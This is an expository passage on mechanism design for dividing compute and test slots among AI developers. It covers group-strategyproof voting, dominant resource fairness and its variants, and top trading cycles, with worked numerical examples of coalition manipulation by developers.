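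The argument works because everything A ranks no higher than five weeks is worse than three weeks for B. In general, let $z$ be the truthful result and $y$ the one that the coalition wants. Participant $i$ can switch before $j$ if

$$\{x : i \text{ likes } x \text{ no better than } z\} \subset \{x : j \text{ strictly prefers } y \text{ to } x\}.$$

Sequential inclusion requires that, for every $y$ and $z$, this relation links any two participants who prefer $y$ to $z$, in one direction or the other, and has no cycles. Larger coalitions can then switch one member at a time, as A and B did. Single-peaked preferences always meet the condition because, for any two people who prefer $y$ to $z$, one person's set of options no better than $z$ contains the other's.

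*Group strategy-proof social choice functions* (Barberà, 2008) gives an example where the condition fails. In the example, two voters choose new members for a club, but the same rule could decide which common tests to run. Suppose the operator runs every test that at least one developer requests. Developer A wants only a cybersecurity test, and developer B wants only a biology test. Each would rather run no test than both, and each least wants the other's test alone. If they report truthfully, the operator runs both tests. Both would be better off if neither requested a test, because the operator would then run none.

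The rule is strategyproof, since a developer that withdraws its request alone is left with only the test it dislikes. But the argument about switching doesn't work here. If A withdraws first, only the biology test remains, which is B's favourite result, so B has no reason to withdraw too and no contradiction follows. The argument fails in the same way if B withdraws first. The preferences in this example are *separable*, meaning that whether a developer wants one test doesn't depend on which others will run. This is a natural assumption for a list of tests, but an operator that makes it can't rely on strategyproofness to stop groups from manipulating the rule.

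Le Breton and Zaporozhets give another condition under which every strategyproof rule is weakly group-strategyproof. All participants must have the same set of possible preferences, and that set must be *rich*. A set is rich if, for any preference in it that ranks $y$ above $x$, where $y$ could be someone's favourite, it also contains a preference with $y$ at the top in which $x$ beats everything it beat or tied with in the first. The separable preferences fail this condition too. A prefers no tests to both, and both to the biology test alone. For no tests to be A's favourite result, A would have to dislike each test, and running both would then come last, below the biology test alone.

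An operator who learns more about the participants may exclude some preferences as unrealistic. Sequential inclusion still holds after this, because it holds or fails separately for each combination of preferences. Richness may no longer hold, because the excluded preferences might be ones that the proof uses.

Barberà shows that a truthful rule for a common choice with at most three possible results needs no further condition to withstand coalitions. In *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, Berga and Moreno (2020) offer a simple check that works for any number of results, provided preferences are strict. Whenever the rule chooses $x$ for one set of reports and $y$ for another, someone must rank $x$ above $y$ in the first set and $y$ above $x$ in the second. A rule that passes this check is weakly group-strategyproof, because a coalition whose members all truly prefer $y$ to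 $x$ contains nobody who could have made that switch, and the outsiders' reports haven't changed. With more than three results, some rules that fail the check still withstand coalitions.

The three-result theorem does not cover the pivotal mechanism because the mechanism uses payments. It decides only yes or no, but participants also care about what they pay, so there are many more than two outcomes.

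For private goods, where each participant receives its own share, Barberà, Berga and Moreno's *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies* (2016) identifies a common structure behind strategyproof rules for matching, division, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions. This structure explains why many of these rules are also group-strategyproof in the weak sense. The second-price auction shows why the result can't extend to the strong sense. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies* gives different sufficient conditions for weak group-strategyproofness, which cover all the rules in the 2016 article and a family of generalised priority rules that the earlier conditions miss.

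| Theorem | Where it applies | What the rule or domain needs | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pycia and Ünver | Finite outcomes, no payments, all strict rankings possible | A strategyproof, non-bossy rule | Strong |
| Barberà and colleagues, 2010 | Common choices | Sequential inclusion | Weak |
| Le Breton and Zaporozhets | Common choices, same possible preferences for all | A rich domain | Weak |
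| Barberà and colleagues, 2016 | Private goods | Conditions shared by many standard rules | Weak |

When developers make one common choice and each has strict preferences over the options, the theorems in the second and third rows also establish the strong standard. An operator that divides compute and worries about free favours still has to check for bossiness.

### Choices that bind everyone

Testing a truthful rule against groups doesn't help if the only strategyproof rules are unacceptable. Suppose the developers must choose one of three common tests, and each may rank them in any strict order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any strategyproof rule with at least three possible results must be dictatorial, meaning that one participant always gets its favourite among those results. Requiring resistance to groups excludes no further rules here, because a dictatorship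 with strict preferences already meets the strong standard.

Root and Ahn derive the theorem by treating a common choice as an allocation in which everybody must receive the same thing. When two developers use an efficient, strategyproof rule and A wants test 1 while B wants test 2, one of them has to give way. If A prevails, it must also prevail when B's favourite is test 3, because otherwise B could sometimes avoid test 1 by pretending to want test 3. The same developer must therefore prevail in any two conflicts that share A's favourite or B's favourite. With three tests, such pairs connect all six possible conflicts, so one developer prevails in every case.

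With two tests, developers A and B can disagree in only two ways. Either A wants test 1 and B wants test 2, or the reverse. A rule can give A its choice in the first case and B its choice in the second, which amounts to running test 1 unless both want test 2. The operator has even more options with separate blocks of compute, because two developers conflict only when they want the same block. It can give A priority for one block and B priority for another.

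Dividing a fixed testing budget among three or more areas runs into the same obstacle, even with strictly convex preferences, which roughly means that developers favour mixtures over extremes. Zhou proved in 1991 that, under such preferences, a strategyproof rule that can produce every possible split must be dictatorial. Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that these preferences form a rich domain, then use their own theorem to derive a slightly weaker version of Zhou's result. With only two areas, the split is a single number and preferences are single-peaked, so the operator can choose the median of the developers' favourite splits, a rule that withstands coalitions.

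Approval ballots are another option. Each developer marks the tests it approves of, the operator runs a fixed number $k$ of the $m$ candidates, and a developer judges the result by how many of its approved tests are run. Developers are therefore indifferent between many possible results, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Running the $k$ tests with the most approvals is strategyproof if the operator breaks ties in the approval counts suitably.

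The impossibility returns under the strong standard. In *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) prove that for every $k$ from 1 to $m-2$, no strongly group-strategyproof rule satisfies *unanimity*. This condition requires only that if all participants approve exactly the same $k$ candidates, the rule selects them.

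A group can manipulate even a dictatorship. Suppose the operator runs two of four tests and A is the dictator, but A approves only test 1. The operator then picks test 2 from a fixed list to fill the second place. If B wants test 3, A can pretend to approve it too, which helps B and leaves A no worse off. The rule is still weakly group-strategyproof, because no group can misreport in a way that makes all its members better off.

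The proof turns a ranking election into an approval election. Each voter who ranks $m$ candidates becomes $m-1$ approval voters. The first approves her top candidate, the second approves her top two, and so on. All of them also approve $k-1$ dummy candidates. Unanimity and the strong standard together imply Pareto efficiency, since otherwise all voters could jointly name a better committee. An efficient rule elects every dummy and one real candidate, so it also serves as a rule for the ranking election. If a ranking voter could gain by lying, her approval voters could tell the corresponding lie together, and some would gain while none lost. The ranking rule is therefore strategyproof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that one voter is its dictator. Caragiannis and colleagues then derive a contradiction from that dictator's power over the approval election.

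The same problem applies to rules that are only approximately optimal. An operator might want to minimise the largest disagreement between any developer's ballot and the chosen tests, and accept a rule that always stays within, say, ten times the minimum. When all developers approve the same $k$ tests, the minimum is zero, so the rule must choose exactly those tests. The rule is therefore unanimous, and it can't be strongly group-strategyproof for any $k$ in the theorem's range.

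## Dividing a pool of compute

Dividing a pool of compute is easier than agreeing on common tests, because each developer cares only about its own share. If the pool holds a single type of compute, a fair and efficient rule can meet the strong standard. If it holds several types of resource, such a rule can still meet the standard as long as every developer needs some of each.

### One type of compute

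Suppose A, B and C can use 20, 50 and 70 units of a 100-unit pool. The *uniform rule* gives each developer what it reports needing, up to a common ceiling, and sets the ceiling just high enough to use up the pool. Here the ceiling is 40, so A receives 20 and B and C receive 40 each. In symbols, developer $i$ receives

$$x_i = \min(r_i, \lambda), \quad \text{where } \lambda \text{ solves } \sum_i \min(r_i, \lambda) = 100.$$

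If the reports add up to less than 100, everyone gets what it asked for.

B and C would both like more, but they are already at the ceiling, so a larger request would not change their shares. Nobody does worse than with an equal split, because the ceiling can't fall below 33.3. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, credits Benassy with noticing in 1982 that this kind of rationing removes the reason to inflate demands. When preferences are single-peaked, it is the only rule that combines efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment, a result that Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, attribute to Sprumont and Ching.

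The uniform rule also meets the strong standard. Moulin proves this as part of a general result on problems in which each participant receives an amount of one good. Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2011), in *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems*, prove it for the egalitarian mechanism, which applies to networks where each supplier can serve only certain recipients and includes the uniform rule as a special case. Both results assume that receiving too much is harmful, but the guarantee still holds for developers, who can leave spare compute idle.

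To see why, let $\lambda$ be the ceiling under truthful reports and $\lambda'$ the ceiling after a coalition lies, and suppose that no member loses. If $\lambda'$ is at least as high as $\lambda$, outsiders receive at least as much as before, and so do the members. The truthful allocation already used the whole pool, so nobody can receive more and no member gains. If $\lambda'$ is lower, no member receives more than $\lambda'$, so every member must need no more than that. But then they all had everything they could use under the old ceiling and had nothing to gain. (If the pool covers all true needs, there is nothing to gain either.)

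A can still report 30 instead of 20, which leaves A no worse off and cuts B and C to 35 each. The standard allows this because A doesn't gain, though a developer that wants to harm its rivals would count their loss as a gain.

The theorems also assume a fixed list of participants. If C applies as two developers that need 35 units each, the ceiling falls to 26.7 and C receives 53.3 units instead of 40. To prevent this, an operator that lets organisations submit several projects, as the UK's open access call does, would have to apply the ceiling to each organisation's total allocation.

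Chandramouli and Sethuraman's network version is useful when software runs only on certain chips. Suppose the pool consists of 60 Nvidia units and 40 Intel units. A and B can use only Nvidia chips, C can use both, and each developer needs 50 units. The *egalitarian mechanism* raises everyone's allocation together until some group has used up all the units open to it. A and B use up the Nvidia chips at 30 units each, while C continues to 40 on the Intel chips. The mechanism meets the strong standard for reports of needs. Developers could also hide that their software runs on a certain chip. When suppliers and recipients both act strategically, a coalition made up only of recipients can't manipulate the mechanism in this way.

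Some companies' preferences have a more complicated shape. Suppose a company must pay part of the cost of its award. With 40 units it can adapt an existing model, and with 100 it can train a new one. With 70 it pays more than for 40 but still can't train the new model, so it likes 70 least of the three. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that if preferences can take any shape with a single best amount, no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees everyone an outcome at least as good as an equal split. They give a similar example of farmers who lose a water subsidy if their allocation falls within a certain range.

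### Several resources in fixed proportions

Moulin describes a "folk impossibility result" that any strategyproof rule for dividing two or more goods must be inefficient, grossly unfair or both. The proofs rely on participants being able to substitute one good for another in many different ways. Computing jobs often don't allow such substitution. If a job needs 4 GB of memory for every processor, extra memory is useless without extra processors.

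Economists call these *Leontief demands*. Let $d_{ir}$ be developer $i$'s need for resource $r$, scaled so that its largest need is 1, and let $A_{ir}$ be the fraction of resource $r$ that it receives. The value of its allocation is the largest $y$ for which it has enough of everything:

$$u_i(A_i) = \max\{y \ge 0 : A_{ir} \ge y\, d_{ir} \text{ for every resource } r\}.$$

A single number describes how well off the developer is, however many resources there are. This makes the problem much more like dividing one good.

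*Dominant resource fairness* (DRF), which Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, equalises this number across participants. It is already used on computing clusters. *Tight Worst-Case Completion-Time Bounds for Dominant Resource Fairness* (Blue, Im and Lindermayr, 2026) lists two widely used cluster management systems, Apache Mesos and Hadoop YARN, as implementations.

In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) explain the rule with an example from the original proposal. Two developers share 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 GB of memory. Each of developer 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of developer 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB.

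The operator first expresses these needs as fractions of total supply. A task of developer 1 takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is its *dominant resource*, the one of which it needs the largest fraction. For developer 2, the fractions are 1/3 and 1/18, so its dominant resource is CPUs. Dividing each developer's fractions by the larger one gives the normalised demands $d_{ir}$. The operator then adds these up for each resource, and the largest total determines the *dominant share* that everyone receives:

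$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

Developer $i$ gets the fraction $x\, d_{ir}$ of each resource $r$.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised demand for CPUs | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Normalised demand for memory | 1 | 1/6 | 7/6 |
| CPUs received | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Memory received | 12 GB | 2 GB | 14 GB |
| Tasks run | 3 | 2 | |

The larger total is 3/2, so $x = 2/3$. Developer 1 receives two-thirds of the memory, and developer 2 receives two-thirds of the CPUs. The remaining 4 GB of memory stay idle because neither developer can use them without more CPUs.

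An equal split would give each developer 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 and 1.5 tasks respectively. Both do better under DRF. In general, no resource's total can exceed the number of developers $n$, so $x$ is at least $1/n$, the share each developer gets from an equal split. This property is called the *sharing incentive*.

DRF is also *envy-free*, meaning that no developer prefers another's allocation to its own. With developer 2's share, developer 1 could run only half a task. Each developer holds the fraction $x$ of its own dominant resource, and no other developer holds more than $x$ of any resource, so no developer would gain by swapping.

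### Why coalitions can't beat DRF

The guarantee holds only if every developer needs some of every resource, and the operator must accept only reports that fit this assumption. Let $x$ be the common share when everyone reports truthfully, which is also the value of each developer's allocation, and let $x'$ be the common share after a coalition lies.

If the share falls, no member receives more than $x'$ of any resource, including its true dominant resource. Every member therefore loses.

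If the share stays the same, no member can receive more than $x$ of its dominant resource, so no member gains.

If the share rises, consider a resource $r$ that runs out under truthful reports. Outsiders haven't changed their reports, so each now receives more of $r$. The coalition $S$ must therefore make do with less:

$$\sum_{i \in S} A'_{ir} \;\le\; 1 - x' \sum_{j \notin S} d_{jr} \;<\; 1 - x \sum_{j \notin S} d_{jr} \;=\; \sum_{i \in S} A_{ir}.$$

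To be as well off as before, a member needs at least as much of $r$ as it had under truthful reports. The coalition no longer has enough of $r$ for all its members, so at least one is worse off. If the coalition contains everyone, the strict inequality becomes an equality because there are no outsiders. A member can still gain only by getting more of $r$, which leaves less than before for some other member.

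DRF therefore meets the strong standard. Parkes and colleagues prove the result for a single liar and call the strong version "easy to verify" when all demands are positive. DRF is also efficient, because one resource always runs out and everyone needs some of it. When developers need computing resources in fixed proportions, DRF provides efficiency, the sharing incentive, envy-freeness and resistance to coalitions.

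So far, we have assumed that each developer could always use a larger allocation. In practice, needs are limited, so a common version of DRF raises all dominant shares together and freezes each developer's share when it reaches its limit. The strong guarantee still holds, by the same argument as for the uniform rule. If the common level falls, only coalition members that already had everything they needed can avoid a loss. If it doesn't fall, outsiders take at least as much of the resource that ran out as before, so no member can gain unless another loses. With a single resource, this version of DRF is the uniform rule.

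### When a developer needs none of something

A pool may contain resources that some developers don't need at all. For example, a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips has no use for Intel ones. Needing none of a resource can lead to a very different allocation from needing a tiny amount. Parkes and colleagues consider one developer that needs resource 1 and a tiny amount of resource 2, alongside two developers with the opposite needs. DRF gives each developer about half of its dominant resource. This uses up resource 2, and nobody can use the other half of resource 1 without it. If the tiny needs are actually zero, the first developer can have all of resource 1.

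To avoid wasting that half, the operator has to run DRF in rounds. After each round, developers that need a resource that has run out drop out, and the others share what is left in the same way. Parkes and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is efficient and envy-free and satisfies the sharing incentive. It also meets the weak standard, but they give an example with five developers in which it fails the strong one. (The labels for the resources below are invented.)

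| Developer | Processors | GPUs | Storage | Share if all are truthful | Share if developer 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If all developers report truthfully, the demands add up to 2 for processors, 3 for GPUs and 2.25 for storage. Everyone therefore gets a share of 1/3 in the first round, which uses up the GPUs. One-third of the processors and a quarter of the storage remain. Developers 2 and 3 split the remaining processors and finish with 1/2 each.

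Now suppose developer 1 claims to need storage as well, with a normalised demand of 3/4. Total demand for storage rises to 3, so storage runs out in the first round together with the GPUs. Developer 3 drops out because it needs storage, and developer 2 takes all the remaining processors. Developer 1 still has its third of the GPUs, plus a quarter of the storage, which it can't use. Developer 2 gains 1/6 and developer 3 loses the same amount.

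The usual check for bossiness would miss this lie because developer 1 receives storage, which changes its allocation but not how much it values that allocation. An operator that tests its own rule should therefore look for reports that change others' allocations without making the reporter worse off. Monitoring use would also help, since developer 1 leaves its storage empty.

Developer 1 gains nothing, so the weak standard still holds. This can be proved by comparing a truthful run with one in which the coalition lies. The two runs are identical until the first round in which a resource that some member needs is used up in either run. If the lie raises the share in that round, outsiders take at least as much of the scarce resource, so the members can't all get more of it. If the lie lowers the share or leaves it unchanged, a member that needs the scarce resource drops out with no more than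 it gets in the truthful run. In both cases, at least one member doesn't gain.

### The price in total output

DRF equalises shares, which can keep their total far below what the pool allows. Suppose 100 developers share three resources. Three are specialists who each need a different single resource, and the other 97 need all three equally. Each resource is then needed by 98 developers, so DRF gives everyone a share of 1/98, for a total of about 1.02. Giving each specialist all of its resource would bring the total to 3.

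With more generalists, the ratio approaches 3, and with $m$ resources it approaches $m$. Parkes and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for any rule that satisfies even one of strategyproofness, envy-freeness and the sharing incentive.

The proof for strategyproofness starts with $n$ generalists. At most $\sqrt{n}$ of them can hold more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of every resource. Strategyproofness means that no other generalist can join this group by posing as a specialist, because it would gain by lying. A counting argument then shows that, when $n$ is large, $m$ developers can become specialists in different resources without any of them joining the group. A specialist still needs a tiny amount of every resource, so a small share of any one limits its total value. As $n$ grows, the specialists' combined value shrinks towards zero, and the generalists' shares never add up to more than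 1.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to DRF, since the alternative in the example leaves 97 of the 100 developers with nothing. The comparison also treats a given share as equally valuable to everyone. *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Bei, Li and Luo, 2022) proposes a measure called the *fair-ratio*, which compares a rule only with the best allocation that satisfies the sharing incentive and is envy-free. The best possible fair-ratio is 1. With two resources, DRF has a fair-ratio of 2, and the paper's new rule, BAL\*, comes close to 4/3 when there are many developers.

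*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) presents a rule for two resources, Corrected Resource Balancing (CRB), that nearly eliminates the loss. With $n$ users, CRB's fair-ratio is at most $1 + 1/n$, and no strategyproof rule with DRF's other properties can guarantee less than $1 + 1/(9n+6)$. On instances generated from Google's records of cluster use, the best fair allocation beat CRB by about 1.1 per cent on average with 10 users and 0.24 per cent with 100.

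CRB first gives each developer enough to do as well as it would under an equal split. It then groups developers by dominant resource and, within each group, favours those that need least of the other resource. Suppose three developers have normalised demands of $(1, 2/5)$, $(1, 1/5)$ and $(1/5, 1)$. DRF gives each a share of 0.45, for a total of 1.36. CRB gives them 0.33, 0.52 and 0.72, for a total of 1.58. The first developer gets only its equal-split guarantee under CRB, because it needs more of the second resource than the other developer in its group.

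With three or more resources, Lou and Luo prove that every deterministic rule that is strategyproof and satisfies the sharing incentive has a fair-ratio of exactly $m$. Randomizing the rule doesn't improve this ratio, even if truth-telling only has to be best on average. Bei and colleagues had already proved the bound for rules with all of DRF's properties when there are four or more resources. An operator that shares processors, memory and storage therefore can't get a better worst-case guarantee by abandoning DRF, although another rule might do better on typical requests.

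### CRB and coalitions

The new rules for two resources have been proved strategyproof, but there is no proof that they resist coalitions. In an invented example with four developers, two of them can manipulate CRB together. Developers 1 and 2 have normalised demands of $(1, 1/2)$, and developers 3 and 4 have $(2/3, 1)$. If developers 1 and 2 both claim $(1, 2/3)$ instead, both can gain.

| Who lies | Developer 1's share | Developer 2's share | Share of developers 3 and 4, each |
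|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.321 |
| Developer 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Developers 1 and 2 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

If developer 1 lies alone, it loses and developer 2 gains. If both lie, both do better than under truthful reports, so CRB fails even the weak standard. No demand in the example is zero, so the failure does not come from the rounds that cause trouble for DRF.

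CRB's formula explains the result. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the fractions of the two resources in use. Let $p$ be the amount of resource 2 that goes to each developer in the first group that has more than its equal-split guarantee, and let $q$ be the corresponding amount of resource 1 in the second group. Where possible, CRB chooses the best allocation that satisfies

$$L_2 - p = L_1 - q.$$

Without $p$ and $q$, the rule's target would be equal use of both resources, and a developer could gain by exaggerating its need for its less important resource. Subtracting $p$ removes one developer's contribution from the balance. This stops one liar, but when there are two, the other's exaggeration still affects the balance.

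The same joint lie works against BAL\* and ASF₂, another of Lou and Luo's rules, though the gains are smaller. Developers 1 and 2 get about 0.298 each from BAL\* and 0.297 from ASF₂ if they are truthful, and 0.300 if both lie. DRF gives all four developers 0.300 when everyone is truthful. CRB raises the total from DRF's 1.20 to 1.21, but it gives developers 1 and 2 slightly less, and they can recover the difference by lying together. If developers might coordinate, an operator with two resources has good reason to accept DRF's lower total.

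### The price in waiting time

Developers may care more about when a job finishes than about how much of the pool they hold at any moment. Suppose four jobs each need a different resource, while two others need all four resources equally. Each job would take one day running alone. Under DRF, three jobs compete for every resource, so all six run at one-third speed and finish after three days. If the operator ran the four single-resource jobs together first and then the other two one at a time, the six would finish after 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 days. The average completion time would fall from three days to one and a half, and no job would finish later than under DRF.

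Blue and colleagues prove that when all jobs start together, DRF's worst-case total completion time is between $1 + \sqrt{D}$ and $4\sqrt{D} + 1$ times the best possible, where $D$ is the number of resources. For two resources, they lower the upper limit to about 3.7. The best possible time comes from a schedule made with advance knowledge of how long every job will take. DRF doesn't need this information, which is a considerable practical advantage because users of British research computing often can't predict their running times.

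*Proportional fairness*, which maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the jobs' speeds, keeps the loss within a constant factor however many resources there are, but it isn't strategyproof in general. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel found a truthful rule that guarantees each participant at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of what proportional fairness would give it. Their rule withholds some resources to achieve this, so it isn't efficient.

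These results concern the finishing times of jobs whose proportions stay fixed. They don't cover developers whose demands change from one round to the next.

### Tasks that have to run whole

DRF's guarantees assume that a developer with half the resources for a task can complete half the task, which is often untrue of a large training run. Parkes and colleagues study the case where participants value only whole tasks but the resources can still be divided.

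DRF remains strategyproof and envy-free and still satisfies the sharing incentive, but it is no longer efficient. Suppose two developers share 100 GPUs, and each task needs 10 GPUs for the first developer and 40 for the second. DRF gives each developer 50 GPUs, so the first runs five tasks and the second runs one and leaves 10 GPUs idle. The first developer could use those 10 to run a sixth task.

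DRF still meets the weak standard when every developer needs some of every resource. A developer can complete another whole task only if its allocation would also be worth more if tasks were divisible, and no coalition can achieve that for all its members. But DRF fails the strong standard, because a developer loses nothing by giving up part of an unfinished task. Suppose A, B and C share 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory (invented figures again). A's task needs 30 CPUs and 3 GB, while B's and C's tasks need 34 CPUs and 3.4 GB each. DRF gives everyone 33.3 CPUs, so only A can run its task. If A claims to need 27 CPUs and 30 GB, its allocation falls to 31.0 CPUs, which is still enough for its task. B and C each get 34.5 CPUs, so they can run their tasks too.

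Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks can't be divided, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also satisfy the sharing incentive, as DRF does for divisible tasks. Suppose two developers, A and B, share 100 GPUs and each needs 51 for a task. An efficient rule lets one of them, say A, run its task. B can then claim that its task needs only 50. B could run such a task with an equal split, so the sharing incentive entitles B to enough GPUs for at least one. That leaves A at most 50, which is too few, so efficiency requires the rule to give B all 100, enough for two of the tasks it claims to have. B gains by lying, because it can now run its real task.

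Envy-freeness is even harder to keep. If two developers each need the whole pool, any efficient rule leaves one with nothing, and that developer envies the other. Parkes and colleagues therefore propose *envy-freeness up to one bundle*, which allows a developer to envy another's allocation only if the envy would disappear were that allocation reduced by what the envious developer needs for one task. An efficient rule can meet this weaker condition, but not if it must also be strategyproof. For example, if two developers each need a third of a resource per task, one runs two tasks and the other runs one. The second developer can claim to need only a sixth per task. The only efficient allocation that meets the condition then gives it two-thirds of the resource, enough to run two real tasks.

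SequentialMinMax, a rule from Parkes and colleagues, gives up truthfulness and keeps the other properties. It allocates resources for one task at a time, choosing a developer whose next task would keep the largest dominant share in the pool as small as possible, and stops when no further task fits. With the tasks of 10 and 40 GPUs, the developers run six tasks and one task respectively, which uses every GPU. The rule is efficient, satisfies the sharing incentive and is envy-free up to one bundle. Because it isn't strategyproof, it also fails both group standards.

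## Assigning whole clusters and evaluation slots

When developers need whole clusters or dated testing slots, the operator must decide who gets which one and cannot compromise on an equal split. If each developer takes one slot and never ranks two slots equally, many efficient rules meet the strong standard. Far fewer do if developers are indifferent between some slots, want several, or must all have equal chances.

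### Trading one slot each

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each hold one month of an evaluator's time and would like to exchange months (an invented example).

| Developer | Holds | Ranking of months, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | March | May, April, March, June |
| B | April | May, June, April, March |
| C | May | March, April, May, June |
| D | June | March, April, June, May |

*Top trading cycles*, a procedure that Shapley and Scarf attributed to David Gale in 1974, works in rounds. Each developer points to the holder of its favourite remaining month. Following these choices from one developer to the next eventually leads back to a developer already visited, so there is always at least one cycle. Each developer in a cycle takes the month held by the developer it points to and leaves, and the others point again.

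In the first round, A and B point to C, while C and D point to A. A and C form a cycle, so A takes May and C takes March. In the second round, B prefers D's June to its own April and D prefers April to June, so they swap. No developer can end up with a month it likes less than its own, because its own month stays available until it leaves.

B wanted May and D wanted March, but they cannot get either month by lying, even together, because A and C point at each other whatever B and D report. To get one, B or D would need help from A or C, and the helper would have to give up its favourite month.

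The same reasoning works for any number of developers. Suppose a coalition's lie changes the allocation, and take the earliest cycle of the truthful run in which someone ends up with a different month. The outsiders in that cycle still want the same months, so the cycle can fail only if one of its coalition members gets a different month. Every month that this member prefers was assigned in an earlier round, and those trades haven't changed, so the member gets a worse month. Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, describe the proof as showing that any coalition needs a "first mover", who ends up with something worse. The strong standard counts only lies that hurt no member, so top trading cycles meets it.

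When each participant starts with one item, top trading cycles is the only rule that is efficient and strategyproof and never leaves anyone worse off than with its own item. Ma proved this in 1994, as Klaus (2026) recounts in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*. Top trading cycles also resists coalitions, so an operator that wants those three properties gets that resistance too.

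### The full class of rules for strict rankings

The slots usually belong to the operator, but it can still run top trading cycles by naming an owner for each slot. One developer may own several. When an owner leaves with one slot, the remaining developers inherit its other slots, and who inherits can depend on which slots have already gone to whom. Pápai described these *hierarchical exchange* rules in 2000. They range from each developer owning one slot to a fixed queue, which economists call a *serial dictatorship*, where the first developer owns every slot, the second inherits whatever the first leaves, and so on.

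All hierarchical exchange rules are efficient and meet the strong standard, but a few other rules do too. Pycia and Ünver (2011), in *Incentive Compatible Allocation and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, found the complete class of such rules, which they call *trading cycles*. Besides owners, these rules allow one *broker* at a time, who controls a slot that it can trade away but can't choose for itself.

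Suppose three testing teams have one slot each, and former employees of developer A run team 1. The operator would rather not send A's model to that team. All three developers rank the teams 1, 2, 3. The operator could let B and C choose first, but A would then get team 3. It could instead make A the broker of team 1, B the owner of team 2 and C the owner of team 3. B and C both point to team 1, and A points to team 2 because it may not point to team 1. A and B trade, so B gets team 1, A gets team 2 and C gets team 3. A would get team 1 only if no other team were left. Pycia and Ünver use the example of a manager who wants to keep her nephew away from one task.

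A rule with two brokers at once would lose either efficiency or strategyproofness. An operator can also exclude brokers altogether by adding Pápai's condition of *reallocation-proofness*. Under this condition, two participants cannot profit by lying together and then swapping what they receive if neither lie alone would have changed the liar's own slot.

The class contains many rules, so an operator can add further requirements. If the operator wants a rule that treats all slots alike, so that relabelling the slots merely relabels the outcome, only serial dictatorships remain, a result that Pycia and Ünver attribute to Svensson. If it cares more about treating developers alike, it can require the rule to be *balanced*, meaning that across all possible combinations of rankings, all developers get their first choice equally often, their second choice equally often, and so on. *Balanced House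 Allocation* (2021) shows that top trading cycles with one slot per owner is essentially the only efficient, strongly group-strategyproof rule with this property. A fixed queue lacks it because the first developer always gets its favourite.

Whether an operator needs the strong standard depends partly on who submits the reports. Pycia and Ünver give the example of a doctor who reports for several transplant patients and can coordinate the reports to help one without harming the rest. In 2003, two Chicago hospitals settled a federal lawsuit over claims that false certificates had exaggerated some patients' illnesses to get them liver transplants sooner. An investor that prepared applications for several startups could coordinate them as the doctor does, without having to persuade anyone to join a coalition.

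### Developers that accept more than one slot

So far, no developer has been indifferent between two slots. Now suppose an operator has one Nvidia cluster and one Intel cluster, and serves three developers, also invented, in the order F, A, B. F's software runs on both clusters, A's only on Nvidia chips and B's only on Intel chips. The operator promises F a cluster it can use but leaves open which one, so that the next developer in line can get the cluster it needs.

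| F's report | F receives | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cluster (the truth) | Intel | Nvidia | Nothing |
| Nvidia only | Nvidia | Nothing | Intel |

If F is truthful, it takes the Intel cluster and B is left out. If F instead claims to need Nvidia chips, B gets the Intel cluster and F is no worse off. The coalition of F and B therefore succeeds by the strong standard, at A's expense. The rule still meets the weak standard, because the member of any coalition who is earliest in the queue already gets the best result that the developers ahead of it allow, so it can't strictly gain.

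Changing the order wouldn't solve the problem. It arises under any efficient rule that would give F the Nvidia cluster over A if F needed only Nvidia, and the Intel cluster over B if F needed only Intel. When F accepts both, the rule can serve only two of the three developers. If it leaves out B, F can get B served by claiming to need Nvidia. If it leaves out A, F can get A served by claiming to need Intel. If it leaves out F, either claim gets F served. F can choose whom to help because it accepts either cluster, and a rule can remove that choice only by making F lose one of the contests. The same would have to hold for A and B whenever they were the flexible ones.

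No rule achieves this for everyone. The impossibility that Shah and Verma cite for yes-or-no preferences holds even when each participant needs just one item. Their own rule, which satisfies as many participants as possible, meets only the weak standard. To see why it meets that standard, suppose every member of a coalition is unsatisfied in the truthful allocation $X$ but would be satisfied by another allocation $Y$. When they report truthfully, they already count as satisfied under $Y$ and unsatisfied under $X$, so lying can't raise $Y$'s score or lower $X$'s. $Y$ therefore still loses to $X$.

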